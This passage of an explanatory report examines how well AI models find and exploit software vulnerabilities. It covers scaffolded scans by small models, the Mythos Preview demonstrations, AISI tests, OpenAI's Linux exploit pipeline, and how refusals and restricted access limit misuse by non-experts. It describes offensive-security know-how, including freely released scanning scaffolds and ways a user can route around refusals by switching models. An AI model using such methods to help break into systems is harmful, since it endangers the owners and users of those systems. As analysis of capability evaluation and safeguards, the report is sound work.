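Larger models also struggle to tell flawed code from its repaired version. *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (2026) cites results for DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-5 and Llama-4-Maverick on pairs of flawed and repaired code, where a model scores only if it judges both versions correctly. They got 17%, 23% and 32% of the pairs right, respectively, while flipping a coin for each version would get 25%. In *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026), a system of several AI agents flagged 82 of 100 flawed samples and 86 of 102 repaired ones, so its flags did not indicate which version it had seen. *Beyond True or False* (2026) examined ten models' reasoning and found that fewer than 30%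 of responses contained correct reasoning about both versions of the same code.

These studies mostly asked a model to judge whether a short piece of code was vulnerable. A model can test its answer much better if a scaffold lets it run the program and check whether it crashes.

### Searching a whole file

Companies and academics soon tested models on the same flaws with less help. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, gave five models either the whole file or only the flawed function, with a plain request to find the vulnerability. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Each model ran eight times per task, which makes 40 answers for each flaw at each amount of code.

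When the models were given the whole FreeBSD file, only two of the 40 answers named the right function as the main problem, and eight more mentioned it after leading with something else. When the models were given only that function, most answers named it. This is weak evidence of skill because there was no other function to name, but at least 24 of the 40 answers also described part of how the flaw worked.

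The OpenBSD flaw has three parts, and no answer identified all of them when the models were given the whole file. Four answers did when the models were given only the function, though one of them concluded that the code was safe. Gemini missed the flaw in all eight attempts.

Vidoc Security, which also sells a vulnerability-finding product, got much better results by adding a step in which the model divided the file into sections before a separate agent examined each one. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the company ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in opencode, an open-source coding agent. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. They also found a flaw that could make the cryptography library Botan mistake a forged certificate for a trusted one. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never found it. Both models only partly succeeded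 on two more flaws, in the video software FFmpeg and the cryptography library wolfSSL.

Testing each file cost less than $30. Neither of the models Vidoc used is small, so its test is evidence about commercial models that anyone could buy in April 2026. Vidoc did not try to build the FreeBSD exploit. The article also doesn't give the number of false alarms. There could have been many, because the plan for the FreeBSD file had 42 sections and the showcased flaw was in one of them.

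Later academic work was less encouraging. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, along with tools for reading and searching the code. Each model had three attempts per flaw. Six of the 54 attempts found the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 made five of the six successful attempts, and no model found the OpenBSD flaw.

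Kimi K2 found none of the six, although it submitted 21 reports, more than either of the others. It had recognised the FreeBSD flaw, and much of the OpenBSD one, when Fort showed it the right function. The most common failure was to settle early on other suspicious code in the same file. Some of that code may also have contained real flaws, but the study scored only the intended ones.

David and Gervais label their Anthropic model Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier in their methods is for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. If the identifier is right, the single success in 18 attempts came from a much older model than Opus 4.7.

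The table compares the results on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws.

| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The flawed function, with background and, for OpenBSD, a hint | Found by 8 of 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 models |
| Semgrep | The flawed function | At least partly explained in 24 or more of 40 runs | Fully explained in 4 of 40 runs |
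| Semgrep | The whole file | Partly explained, as the main finding, in 2 of 40 runs | Fully explained in 0 of 40 runs |
| Vidoc Security | The whole file, which the model divided into sections | Found in 6 of 6 runs | Found in 3 of 6 runs |
| David and Gervais | The whole file, with tools for reading code | Found in 4 of 9 runs | Found in 0 of 9 runs |

The tests in these rows used different models and standards of success, so small differences between their results mean little. The most useful comparison is for Opus 4.6, which both companies tested. It missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts on the whole file but found it in all three attempts when it worked through the file in sections. Dividing up the file is a simple step that plausibly explains a good part of the gap, though other differences in prompts and tools may also have contributed.

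### Scanning everything with a cheap model

Fort responded to the complaint about isolated code by building a scanner that did not need anyone to isolate the code first. The scanner, described in *System Over Model*, is a short program that sends every file in a project to a small model. The model writes a briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews its findings sceptically over several rounds before a final decision. It can search the project for related code, but it cannot run anything.

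On the file with the FreeBSD flaw, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. After the fix, they reported it in only one of 18. GPT-OSS-20b shows the effect of the extra steps most clearly. When it saw only the function, it flagged the repaired version in all three runs. Inside the scanner, it never flagged the repaired version, but it missed the real flaw in one of three runs. The test counted only reports of that flaw, so the scanner could still have raised other false alarms about the same file.

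Fort then ran the scanner on the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scanner used GPT-5.4-nano, at that time OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model. This scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the other experiments cost less than $100 in total. The FreeBSD scan led to several reports to the maintainers, who had confirmed at least one previously unfixed bug when Fort published. A more serious memory flaw, about 26 years old, was still under investigation.

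That is impressive for such a cheap model, but it had human help. Hundreds of findings survived the model's own review, and Fort's team checked the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores by hand, with the help of coding assistants. The team had also written the scanner's instructions, which contain a lot of knowledge about common flaws. Fort reports that the scanner would probably miss most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had found, and does not report that the scanner found the showcased OpenBSD flaw.

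The outside researcher clearbluejar later ran the scanner on two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card, as reported in *System Over Model, Tested*. The test covered the part of FreeBSD that contained the showcased flaw, about 50 files. Gemma 4 31B returned 30 findings that had survived the scanner's review. The researcher checked all 30 against the source code, and only one was a real defect, an unrelated fault that could make the system hang. The showcased flaw was not among them, nor was it among the 21 findings that GPT-OSS-20b returned.

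The misses were mostly due to chance. Gemma caught the flaw in the next 17 scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding passed review in 11 of 14 further tries. The false alarms were the lasting problem. At Gemma's rate, scanning the whole kernel would produce about 21,000 findings. Fort got hundreds, so the number of false alarms seems to depend heavily on the model or the code.

clearbluejar, who sells a course on this kind of work, then added one more step in which the same model had to check whether an attacker could actually reach the suspect code. It cut Gemma's 30 findings to five, all of which still needed checking by hand. When clearbluejar fed in the showcased flaw separately, it survived the filter five times out of five.

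Scanning the same code repeatedly with a model makes it more likely to find a flaw, but also produces more false alarms. Suppose a model finds a certain flaw 50% of the time and wrongly flags a file with no flaws 5% of the time. If its runs are independent, four runs raise the chance of finding the flaw to 94% and the chance of a false alarm on each file with no flaws to 19%.

AISLE's own benchmark, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), shows how much repetition helps. Ten small models received the names of the relevant files and scanned them four times for 95 flaws that AISLE's systems had already discovered. Nearly two thirds of the successes appeared in only some of the four runs. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 flaws, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash found 62, and GPT-OSS-20b found 40.

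The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code and 63% in PHP code, two languages used for websites, but only 31% in C, the language of most operating systems. The WordPress plugin in which Otto found a flaw is written in PHP, so beginners with cheap models may do considerably better on programs like it than the disappointing results on OpenBSD suggest.

The benchmark's authors all work for or with AISLE, which they disclose, and they published the data so others could check it. Every task contained a flaw, so the results cannot show how often the models would report flaws in sound code. The flaws were also public, so some models may have been trained on them. Anthropic gave this as a reason for testing Mythos Preview on unknown flaws, because it can be hard to tell whether a model discovered a known flaw or recalled it from training. Recall is a less likely explanation for Fort's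 first result, because some of the models, including GPT-OSS-20b, came out in 2025, before the FreeBSD flaw was public.

### Does the system matter more than the model?

Fort concludes that a company's advantage in AI security comes from its system (the scaffold and the security expertise that went into it) rather than its model. A good system narrows the search to a small piece of code before the model examines it closely, so it is fair to test a model on a small piece of code. The system can then run a cheap model on all the code, but has to select where to run an expensive one.

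Semgrep draws a different lesson from the same flaws. It argues that discovering a flaw is far harder than recognising one that somebody else has already found, and that a rediscovery means little unless we also know how many false alarms the model raised. On this view, Fort's first test removed the hardest part, which is discovering the flaw.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because part of a system's job is deciding where to look. De Wachter and colleagues, who work at the companies Cyrex and Deus Rex, built a scaffold that uses fixed rules to pick out suspicious functions and the 4-billion-parameter model to rank them. They searched more than 4,000 projects this way and confirmed 187 memory flaws. But when they tested the scaffold on 75 known flaws, only 18 reached the model. The rules missed some of the others, and a limit on the number of functions sent to the model excluded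 the rest. The model ranked 16 of the 18 among the top 25 functions in their projects, compared with about 11 expected from a random order.

So the scaffold lost 57 of the 75 flaws before the model could affect the result. This fits Semgrep's view that finding where a flaw is is the hard part, and Fort's view that a better system would find more. De Wachter and colleagues think careful scaffold design matters more than model size, but they say they did not test this directly.

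A direct test would vary the model while keeping the system fixed, then vary the system while keeping the model fixed. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) does the first, running different models in a research system on 54 known vulnerabilities. Flagship models such as GPT-5 each exploited 37 to 41 of them and cost $2,429 to $3,051 for the whole set. The open-weight GLM-5 exploited nearly as many, 35, for $392. Lightweight models exploited 26 or 27, about a third fewer than the flagships.

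Simecek and colleagues also kept the system fixed while changing the model, and the number of flaws found ranged from 38 to 65. AISLE's own data therefore count against the strongest version of its argument, that the model hardly matters.

Results also depend on the system a model runs in. *Antaeus* (2026) tested the same models with a purpose-built system and with a simpler set-up. Both Claude and GPT models did better with the purpose-built system, which found the same flaw again in more than 85% of repeated runs, compared with under 60% for ordinary agents.

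How much the model matters probably depends on how much code it has to search. *Antares* (2026) describes models of 1 and 3 billion parameters trained only to locate flawed files. They beat every other system in the comparison on projects smaller than 100 kilobytes. On projects larger than 10 megabytes (the FreeBSD kernel is far larger), GPT-5.5 did better than they did because locating the flaw required understanding how the program's parts fit together.

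A model also needs some minimum ability to run an elaborate system. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), Niels Provos, who added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, describes a system he built in which several agents form a theory about a flaw and test it by running code. With the open-weight GLM 5.1, the system found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library without manual steering. A smaller model he tried could not operate the system. GLM 5.1 also needed the provider's hardware rather than an ordinary computer.

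Nearly everyone who has tested this has a commercial interest in the result. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc each concluded that the tools around the model are very important, and each sells such tools. Anthropic benefits if people believe that only its model can do the job. Their numbers can still be right, and several of them published their transcripts or code, but their headlines are less trustworthy than their tables. For example, Semgrep's article opens with the claim that none of the models found the two flaws without "extremely revealing hints", but its own table shows that three models identified the flawed FreeBSD function in every run when given only that function.

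### What a non-expert could do with a small model

The tests with isolated code are most realistic for N-days, because a beginner can use the patch to identify the right function to give a small model. But the model's answer is also least useful in this case, because the flaw is already public and the beginner still needs an exploit.

To find an unknown flaw with a small model, a non-expert would need a scaffold, but one built by someone else may be enough, and Fort, Provos and clearbluejar all released their code for free. This weakens the argument that small models are harmless without expert scaffolding, because an expert has to build a scaffold only once, and then anyone who can install it gets much of the benefit.

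But someone still has to judge the results a scaffold produces. A beginner who picked at random from Gemma's 30 findings would have had about a 3% chance of choosing the real defect, and that defect would not have let them break in. clearbluejar could sort the list by reading the code. Even after the extra filter, someone had to examine five findings and work out that an apparent flaw was harmless.

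A beginner could ask a stronger model to do the sorting. Fort's team used coding assistants for some of it, and De Wachter and colleagues used stronger agents and human reviewers. But a beginner with access to a stronger model has little reason to use a small one as well. The savings matter much more to a company scanning thousands of projects than to someone trying to break into one machine. In RAND's re-test, a commercial agent completed all the challenges for less than $20, so price probably doesn't stop most non-experts.

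A beginner can best check a finding by having the model build a working exploit, and this is the task where weaker models fall furthest behind. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compares scores on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits: 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5, 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.4 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. Even GLM-5.2 is a large model, much larger than those in Fort's first test. Cloudflare, which had early access to Mythos Preview, noticed a similar difference. Earlier models would find an interesting bug, describe it well and then stop, while Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit.

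AISLE does not dispute this. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort claims that the company's full system matches Mythos Preview at finding unknown flaws, but expressly does not claim that it matches the model at writing exploits. Attackers need that ability, but defenders often don't, because a maintainer can fix a flaw that nobody has exploited.

GLM-5's 35 successes on the Java vulnerabilities show that open-weight models can build some exploits when a specialised system guides them. Smaller models are also improving, and most of those tested in April are already old. None of these studies put a non-expert in charge, so nobody has measured how much a small model helps one. Judging by the false alarms and the ExploitBench scores, a beginner with only a small model would probably get a list of suspected flaws and no reliable way to use them.

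## How can a model's ability be told apart from the way it was demonstrated?

Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw every time in Semgrep's whole-file test and found it every time in Vidoc's, so the difference came from the set-up or from luck. Every published result depends on both the model's ability and the demonstration conditions, meaning everything the test's designers chose, such as the code shown, the hints, the number of attempts and the defences switched on.

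### GPT-4 and the 87% figure

An agent's success rate can depend heavily on whether it is given a description of the vulnerability. In an early test, reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built a simple agent on GPT-4 and asked it to exploit 15 known vulnerabilities on practice copies of the software. ("One-day" is their term for an N-day.) The agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) when it could read a description of each flaw, but only one (7%) when it could not.

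The 87% figure is relevant for N-days, because someone who attacks an unpatched machine through a published flaw can read the description too. Someone hunting for unknown flaws has no description, so the 7% figure applies.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. That is probably only part of the explanation. Without descriptions, the agent still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases, but it exploited just one of those five. So the descriptions seem to have helped with the exploiting as well. (The agent may have spotted some of these flaws in only one of its tries, which would have left it few chances to follow up.)

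In the 87% figure, a flaw also counts as exploited if any of five tries worked. A single try worked 40% of the time and cost $3.52 on average. The 87% is more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying, but if failed tries would set off alarms, the 40% matters more.

Memorization probably doesn't explain much of the agent's success, because 11 of the 15 flaws were newer than GPT-4's training data and the agent exploited nine of those. It exploited all four of the older flaws, but four is too few to show that it did better on older ones. But the agent could search the web, so it may have found some of the answers there.

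Nine other models and two popular vulnerability scanners scored zero. The scanners' zero is weaker evidence, because the researchers could not run them on several of the flaws.

Later surveys do not always repeat the conditions. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) says that GPT-4 had the vulnerability descriptions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the 87% figure in its passage on autonomous exploitation without mentioning them, so a reader could easily conclude that GPT-4 worked out the attacks unaided.

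### Anthropic's demonstration of Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues published their technical account of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On the same day, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected companies and open-source developers early access to the model to secure their software.

In a fairly simple set-up, the researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment without internet access, and asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability. The model worked as an agent, so it could run the program and test its guesses. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most promising, and a final copy screened the reports. Unlike the small models in Fort's first test, this model was not told which function to examine.

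Opus 4.6 found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from websites, and Mozilla patched them. Anthropic then tested how often Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could turn those flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway in another 29 cases.

According to a footnote, the target was a stand-in for one part of Firefox. It lacked the process sandbox, which confines malicious code that has taken over a web page, and the browser's other layered defences. The 181 exploits are therefore not 181 ways to take over a Firefox user's computer. They also rely on fewer than 181 separate flaws. Flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile review, counts only two bugs behind the demonstration, which it treats as a failure that Anthropic presented as a success.

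That is too strong, because Opus 4.6 had the same easy target and succeeded only twice. Removing the defences may even have made the comparison more informative, since the test would have shown no difference between the models if both had failed against the complete browser.

Carlini and colleagues also report an exploit that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped a browser's sandboxes, which would be a much more serious result. But in their longer description of the browser work, they say that the model produced the initial exploits alone and that the researchers then "worked with Mythos Preview" to make them more severe. It is unclear how much the researchers contributed to the final result.

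Another comparison in the same account is better evidence, because the models had the same inputs and number of attempts, and nobody had picked out the flaws beforehand. Anthropic ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash each model could cause from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets. Ten is a large improvement on none, but it means that only about one attempt in 700 reached level 5.

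In the OpenBSD search, the successful run cost under $50 and all the runs together cost nearly $20,000. The successful run is the fair comparison for a small model that someone has pointed at the right function, and the full search is the fair comparison for a scanner that works through a whole operating system. The $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings, so if there were 40 of them, each cost about $500.

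Anthropic's tests on known Linux flaws raise the same problem with success rates. The researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 flaws, and it chose 40 that looked exploitable. More than half of its attempts on those 40 succeeded, and the researchers wrote up the two successes that they thought best showed what the model could do. The success rate could accurately be reported as over 50% of the flaws attempted or over 20% of the flaws listed, but someone who read only the write-ups would see two successes and no failures.

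In a few cases the model referred to published explanations of how to exploit the same flaw, so some of its success came from memory. The two exploits in the write-ups also depend on a setting that is turned off on most well-secured machines.

Anthropic also published failures, which makes its account more credible. Linux's layered defences stopped the model from turning any flaw it could trigger remotely into a working exploit, even after several thousand scans.

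### Claims that outsiders could not check

Anthropic claimed thousands of serious vulnerabilities, but readers had to take most of that claim on trust because over 99% of the findings were still unpatched and therefore secret. In support, Anthropic offered a review by outside contractors and a set of hashes.

The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the 198 reports and came within one level of it in 98%. But Anthropic sent its most severe findings for review first, so the reports were not a random sample. If the contractors saw the model's rating before giving their own, it may have influenced them.

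The overall figure has held up. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reports 88% exact agreement across 1,868 findings as of 2 November. The breakdown is less flattering:

| Claude's rating | Findings | Security firms gave the same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 56% |
| High | 1,128 | 96% |
| Medium | 404 | 91% |
| Low | 34 | 79% |

Agreement is high overall because most of the findings are in the "high" category, where Claude and the firms nearly always agree. The firms lowered 44% of the findings that Claude had rated critical, mostly by one level. Anthropic says this is because the firms know more about how each project judges severity. In April, Anthropic suggested that it might have "over a thousand more critical severity vulnerabilities". If that estimate came from Claude's own ratings, applying the later agreement rate would leave about 560 of the 1,000, plus a few that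 Claude had rated too low.

A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a document. Changing one character of the document produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the hash or to write a second document that has the same one. The check works as follows:

1. Anthropic writes a report on an unpatched flaw and publishes only its hash.
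2. After the flaw is public, Anthropic publishes the report.
3. Anyone can calculate the report's hash and compare it with the earlier one.

If a published report matches the hash Anthropic posted earlier, Anthropic must have had exactly that report when it posted the hash. Anthropic also can't quietly drop an embarrassing claim, because the unexplained hash stays on the list. But a hash proves nothing about a document that is still secret, and Carlini and colleagues admit that the files could be empty. Even after publication, a match does not show how many attempts the model needed or how much people helped.

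The April account contains 15 hashes. By November, Anthropic's dashboard listed more than 90 public CVE records for flaws its models had found, about ten of them rated critical. One flaw is in wolfSSL, a cryptography library. Anthropic says Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that could make a fake bank website look legitimate. Another is in Firecracker, a program that cloud companies use to keep customers' systems apart. This flaw fits the April description of one in an unnamed program of the same type, but confirming the match would require the original document.

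Outsiders still can't check most of the findings. The dashboard lists 37,966 candidates, of which security firms have reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% as valid. Anthropic has reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who have patched 629. The 94% includes flaws that others had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix. It is also a poor guide to the 31,590 candidates that the firms haven't reviewed, because Anthropic prioritises the most serious ones.

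In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity, who tracks these findings for a security company, calls the record "a staggering failure". Garrity counts only 217 fixes, a number Poireault (2026) repeats in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The 217 figure comes from the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the dashboard's total is 629. Both numbers are poor measures of the model's ability because they depend on how quickly people can review and repair the code.

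Garrity's figures for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, are a better reason for doubt. The curl maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports from an Anthropic scanning service, accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had nine left to assess. They accepted 24% of the reports they had assessed, compared with the security firms' 94%. These reports had not gone through the firms first, and one project may not be typical. Still, the gap suggests that the measured accuracy depends a lot on who judges the reports and how much they were checked beforehand.

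Some evidence also comes from outside Anthropic's accounts. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. But Garrity could attribute only 442 CVEs to Anthropic in seven months, about 0.5% of the year's total. Companies that used Mythos Preview may not have credited it, and other companies used different models, so the surge is much better evidence about AI in general than about Mythos Preview.

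### AISI's independent evaluation

For *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI tested the model on its own tasks, without relying on examples that Anthropic had chosen. The model finished The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment, getting stuck on the ordinary office systems before it reached that equipment.

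AISI and Anthropic compared the same two models and found very different gaps between them. In Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview produced about 90 times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.6, but in AISI's network test it completed only 1.4 times as many steps on average. The tasks and the scoring both differed. AISI's average gives credit for partial progress, while an exploit normally counts only if it works.

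All-or-nothing scoring can turn a small advantage into a huge one. Suppose that one model succeeds at each step of a 32-step attack 96% of the time and another 90% of the time. They finish the whole attack with probability

0.96³² ≈ 27% and 0.90³² ≈ 3%

so the better model is only 1.07 times as reliable at each step but finishes about eight times as often. Both comparisons are legitimate. An attacker cares about finishing, but the step-by-step figure gives a better idea of how close the weaker model is to catching up.

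AISI says that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended business networks on its own, once it has been given access. Because the ranges had no active defenders, AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. Its results confirm that Mythos Preview was better at hacking than earlier models. However, AISI did not check Anthropic's claims about previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in browsers and operating systems, so those claims still depend on what Anthropic discloses.

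The name "Mythos Preview" also covered more than one version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer version in May, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The increase from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck with so few attempts, but finishing Cooling Tower at all was new. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company says is better still at finding vulnerabilities.

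### How the conditions can favour either side

A frontier developer and a company that sells tools for cheaper models can each get the result they want without reporting a false number. Suppose that two models would find a certain set of flaws at these invented rates:

| | Flawed function shown | Whole codebase |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 95% | 40% |
| Cheap model | 90% | 2% |

A developer who compares its frontier model on the isolated function with the cheap model on the whole codebase can report a lead of 93 points. A critic who compares the cheap model on the isolated function with the frontier model on the whole codebase can report that the cheap model is 50 points better. A fair comparison stays within one column of the table, and there the frontier model leads by 5 points and by 38. No single figure describes its advantage, because the advantage depends on how much searching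 the model has to do.

Other conditions can mislead in both directions too.

| Condition | How it can favour the frontier model | How it can favour the cheap rival |
|---|---|---|
| Code shown | Its developer narrows the search first but tests older models without that help | The testers hand the rival a function that the frontier model had to find |
| Hints | Staff tell it what kind of flaw to expect | Somebody who has read about the flaw writes the prompt |
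| Attempts counted | The developer reports only the run that worked | The testers count one success in many tries as "found" |
| Chosen examples | The developer writes up its best exploits | The testers try to reproduce only the easiest ones |
| Defences off | Exploits work that the complete product would stop | A plausible plan counts as an exploit because nobody runs it |
| Memorised answers | The model has read a published solution | The testers use a flaw that became public before the rival's training ended |
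| Expert-built scaffold | Specialists tune the scaffold to their own model | The scaffold supplies security knowledge that the rival lacks |
| Who judges success | The developer's staff or contractors decide | The testers accept a vague mention of the right code |

People also leave out test conditions when they retell results that favour cheaper models. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), a sceptical essay, says AISLE replicated "many of Anthropic's published anecdotes" with smaller and cheaper models. That sentence doesn't mention that AISLE's first test gave the models the relevant function. This is the same sort of omission as quoting GPT-4's 87% success rate without saying that it was given descriptions of the vulnerabilities.

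### OpenAI's Linux pipeline

A result can be well documented and still not show whether models help non-experts. In OpenAI's $1.2 million Linux run from mid-October 2026, for example, a system of agents did the work. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that the agents analysed 2,308 possible flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them by running code, and then built 948 exploits that could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Security researchers review each finding before OpenAI reports it.

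This is strong evidence of ability because OpenAI published how many candidates failed as well as how many succeeded, and the agents had to demonstrate the flaws on a running system. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber. Progress was also rapid, since OpenAI had reported only 24 exploits of this type from an earlier model in June.

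A third of the flaws were already under public discussion, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026). If the agents had access to those discussions, they may not have found some of the flaws independently. Excluding that third would still leave more than 600 exploits.

But no non-experts took part. OpenAI's specialists designed the pipeline, chose Linux as the target and knew what to do with the results. The $1.2 million does not include their salaries. The exploits also only work if the attacker can already run programs on the machine, so they cover only one part of a typical attack. OpenAI's figures therefore don't show how many of the 948 exploits, if any, a beginner could have obtained with the same pipeline.

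The same applies when experts use a model directly. OpenAI describes how engineers at the security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build an automated bug-testing lab in less than a day. They estimate that the job would normally take at least several weeks. The engineers set the objectives and refined the prompts, so this suggests a large gain for experts. Anthropic's story about its own engineers is more relevant to non-experts because those engineers had no security training, but it doesn't include a success rate.

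### Controls for a fair test

A test could separate a model's ability from its presentation much better with six controls:

- **The same inputs for every model.** Each model should get the same code, instructions, tools and budget. Since one scaffold may happen to suit one model, the testers should use at least two and publish the results for both.
- **Whole codebases.** The testers should run each model on the complete program and again on the isolated function. The difference between the scores shows how much the model depends on somebody else to narrow the search.
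- **Patched decoys.** Some of the programs should be repaired versions, without any label. A simple score is sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a model that calls everything vulnerable and one for a model that is always right.
- **Flaws newer than the training data.** The models should also have no web access, unlike the agent that Fang and colleagues tested.
- **All attempts and costs.** The report should include failed runs and abandoned targets. The average cost of a success is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, which for GPT-4 in 2024 was $3.52 / 0.40 = $8.80.
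- **Blind grading.** The graders should not know which model wrote a report, how severe the model thought the flaw was, or whether the code was a decoy.

Requiring a model to find new flaws (zero-days) rules out memorisation, but nobody knows how many a program contains, so testers can't calculate what share the model missed. Maintainers could help by telling testers about flaws they have found but not yet announced. Testers would then know which flaws the model should find, and the model could not have seen them in training.

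These controls would make tests more expensive, but not prohibitively so. If each run cost as much as Anthropic's OpenBSD search, testing five models on both a flawed and a repaired version of an operating system would cost about $200,000, a sixth of what OpenAI spent on its Linux run.

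## Do refusals and restricted access keep these abilities from non-experts?

Refusals and access rules make a company's own models harder for non-experts to misuse, but they seem to delay wider access to hacking abilities by months rather than prevent it. Models that anyone can download have mostly matched closed models' scores on hacking tests four to seven months later.

### Two kinds of barrier

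Developers train models to decline certain requests, and some also run a classifier, a separate program that checks conversations and blocks those that look dangerous. Developers can also restrict a model's release, offering it only to users they have vetted.

Testing a model with its safeguards off estimates its ability, while testing it with them on estimates what an ordinary customer can get from it, and the two results can differ completely. In 2026 the security company Forescout gave eight models two exploit-building tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex failed because it refused to try. An older OpenAI model had completed both tasks a year earlier with a researcher's guidance, so the failure is almost no evidence about what GPT-5.3-Codex can do.

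Restricting a model's release also creates a gap between its measured ability and the help non-experts get from it. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview when the public could not use it, so the model gave ordinary beginners no uplift at the time.

A non-expert who can't use one model can also try another, so the effect of a barrier depends on the alternatives:

effect of the barrier = success rate with the blocked model − success rate with the best alternative

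Suppose 60% of novices would succeed with a certain model, 50% with a downloadable one and 10% with a search engine. If the search engine is the only alternative, blocking the first model prevents 50 successes per 100 novices. If the downloadable model is also available, blocking the first model prevents only 10. A test of the first model would give the same 60% success rate in both cases.

### What refusals did in RAND's trial

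In RAND's trial, refusals affected half of the AI group, or roughly 39 people. About 16 of them (40%) had to follow up three or more times. Aguirre and colleagues conclude that this made participants less efficient. In an eight-hour session, the lost time may also have stopped a few people from finishing a chain.

The trial can't show how many, because everyone with AI used models that had their safeguards on. Comparing people who met refusals with those who didn't would be misleading, since people who got further into an attack probably had more reason to ask for something a model would refuse. Researchers could measure the safeguards' effect by switching them off for a random half of the AI group. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark to test how consistently models decline harmful goals.

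Safeguards have become stricter since the trial. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models now block most cyber work. Its October rules still let any customer review code for security problems, look for vulnerabilities in their own source code and patch known ones. However, the company's classifiers may interrupt work such as checking whether an exploit works.

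The barrier therefore applies mostly to the stages after discovery. This seems sensible, because a beginner can do little damage with a list of suspected flaws and no exploit. But defenders also need to test exploits, and a classifier often can't distinguish their requests from a criminal's. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards still block some legitimate programming.

### Project Glasswing and the current access rules

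Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview because it did not trust refusals and classifiers to contain the model. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards that a wider release would need.

Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 organisations. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that the partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The US government also has a say in who gets access. Moon (2026) reports in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that Anthropic obtained its permission in June before restoring access for selected organisations.

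In October, Anthropic moved to a three-tier system, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Every tier includes Mythos models, which by early December meant Claude Mythos 5.2.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default, but an individual's access covers only that person |
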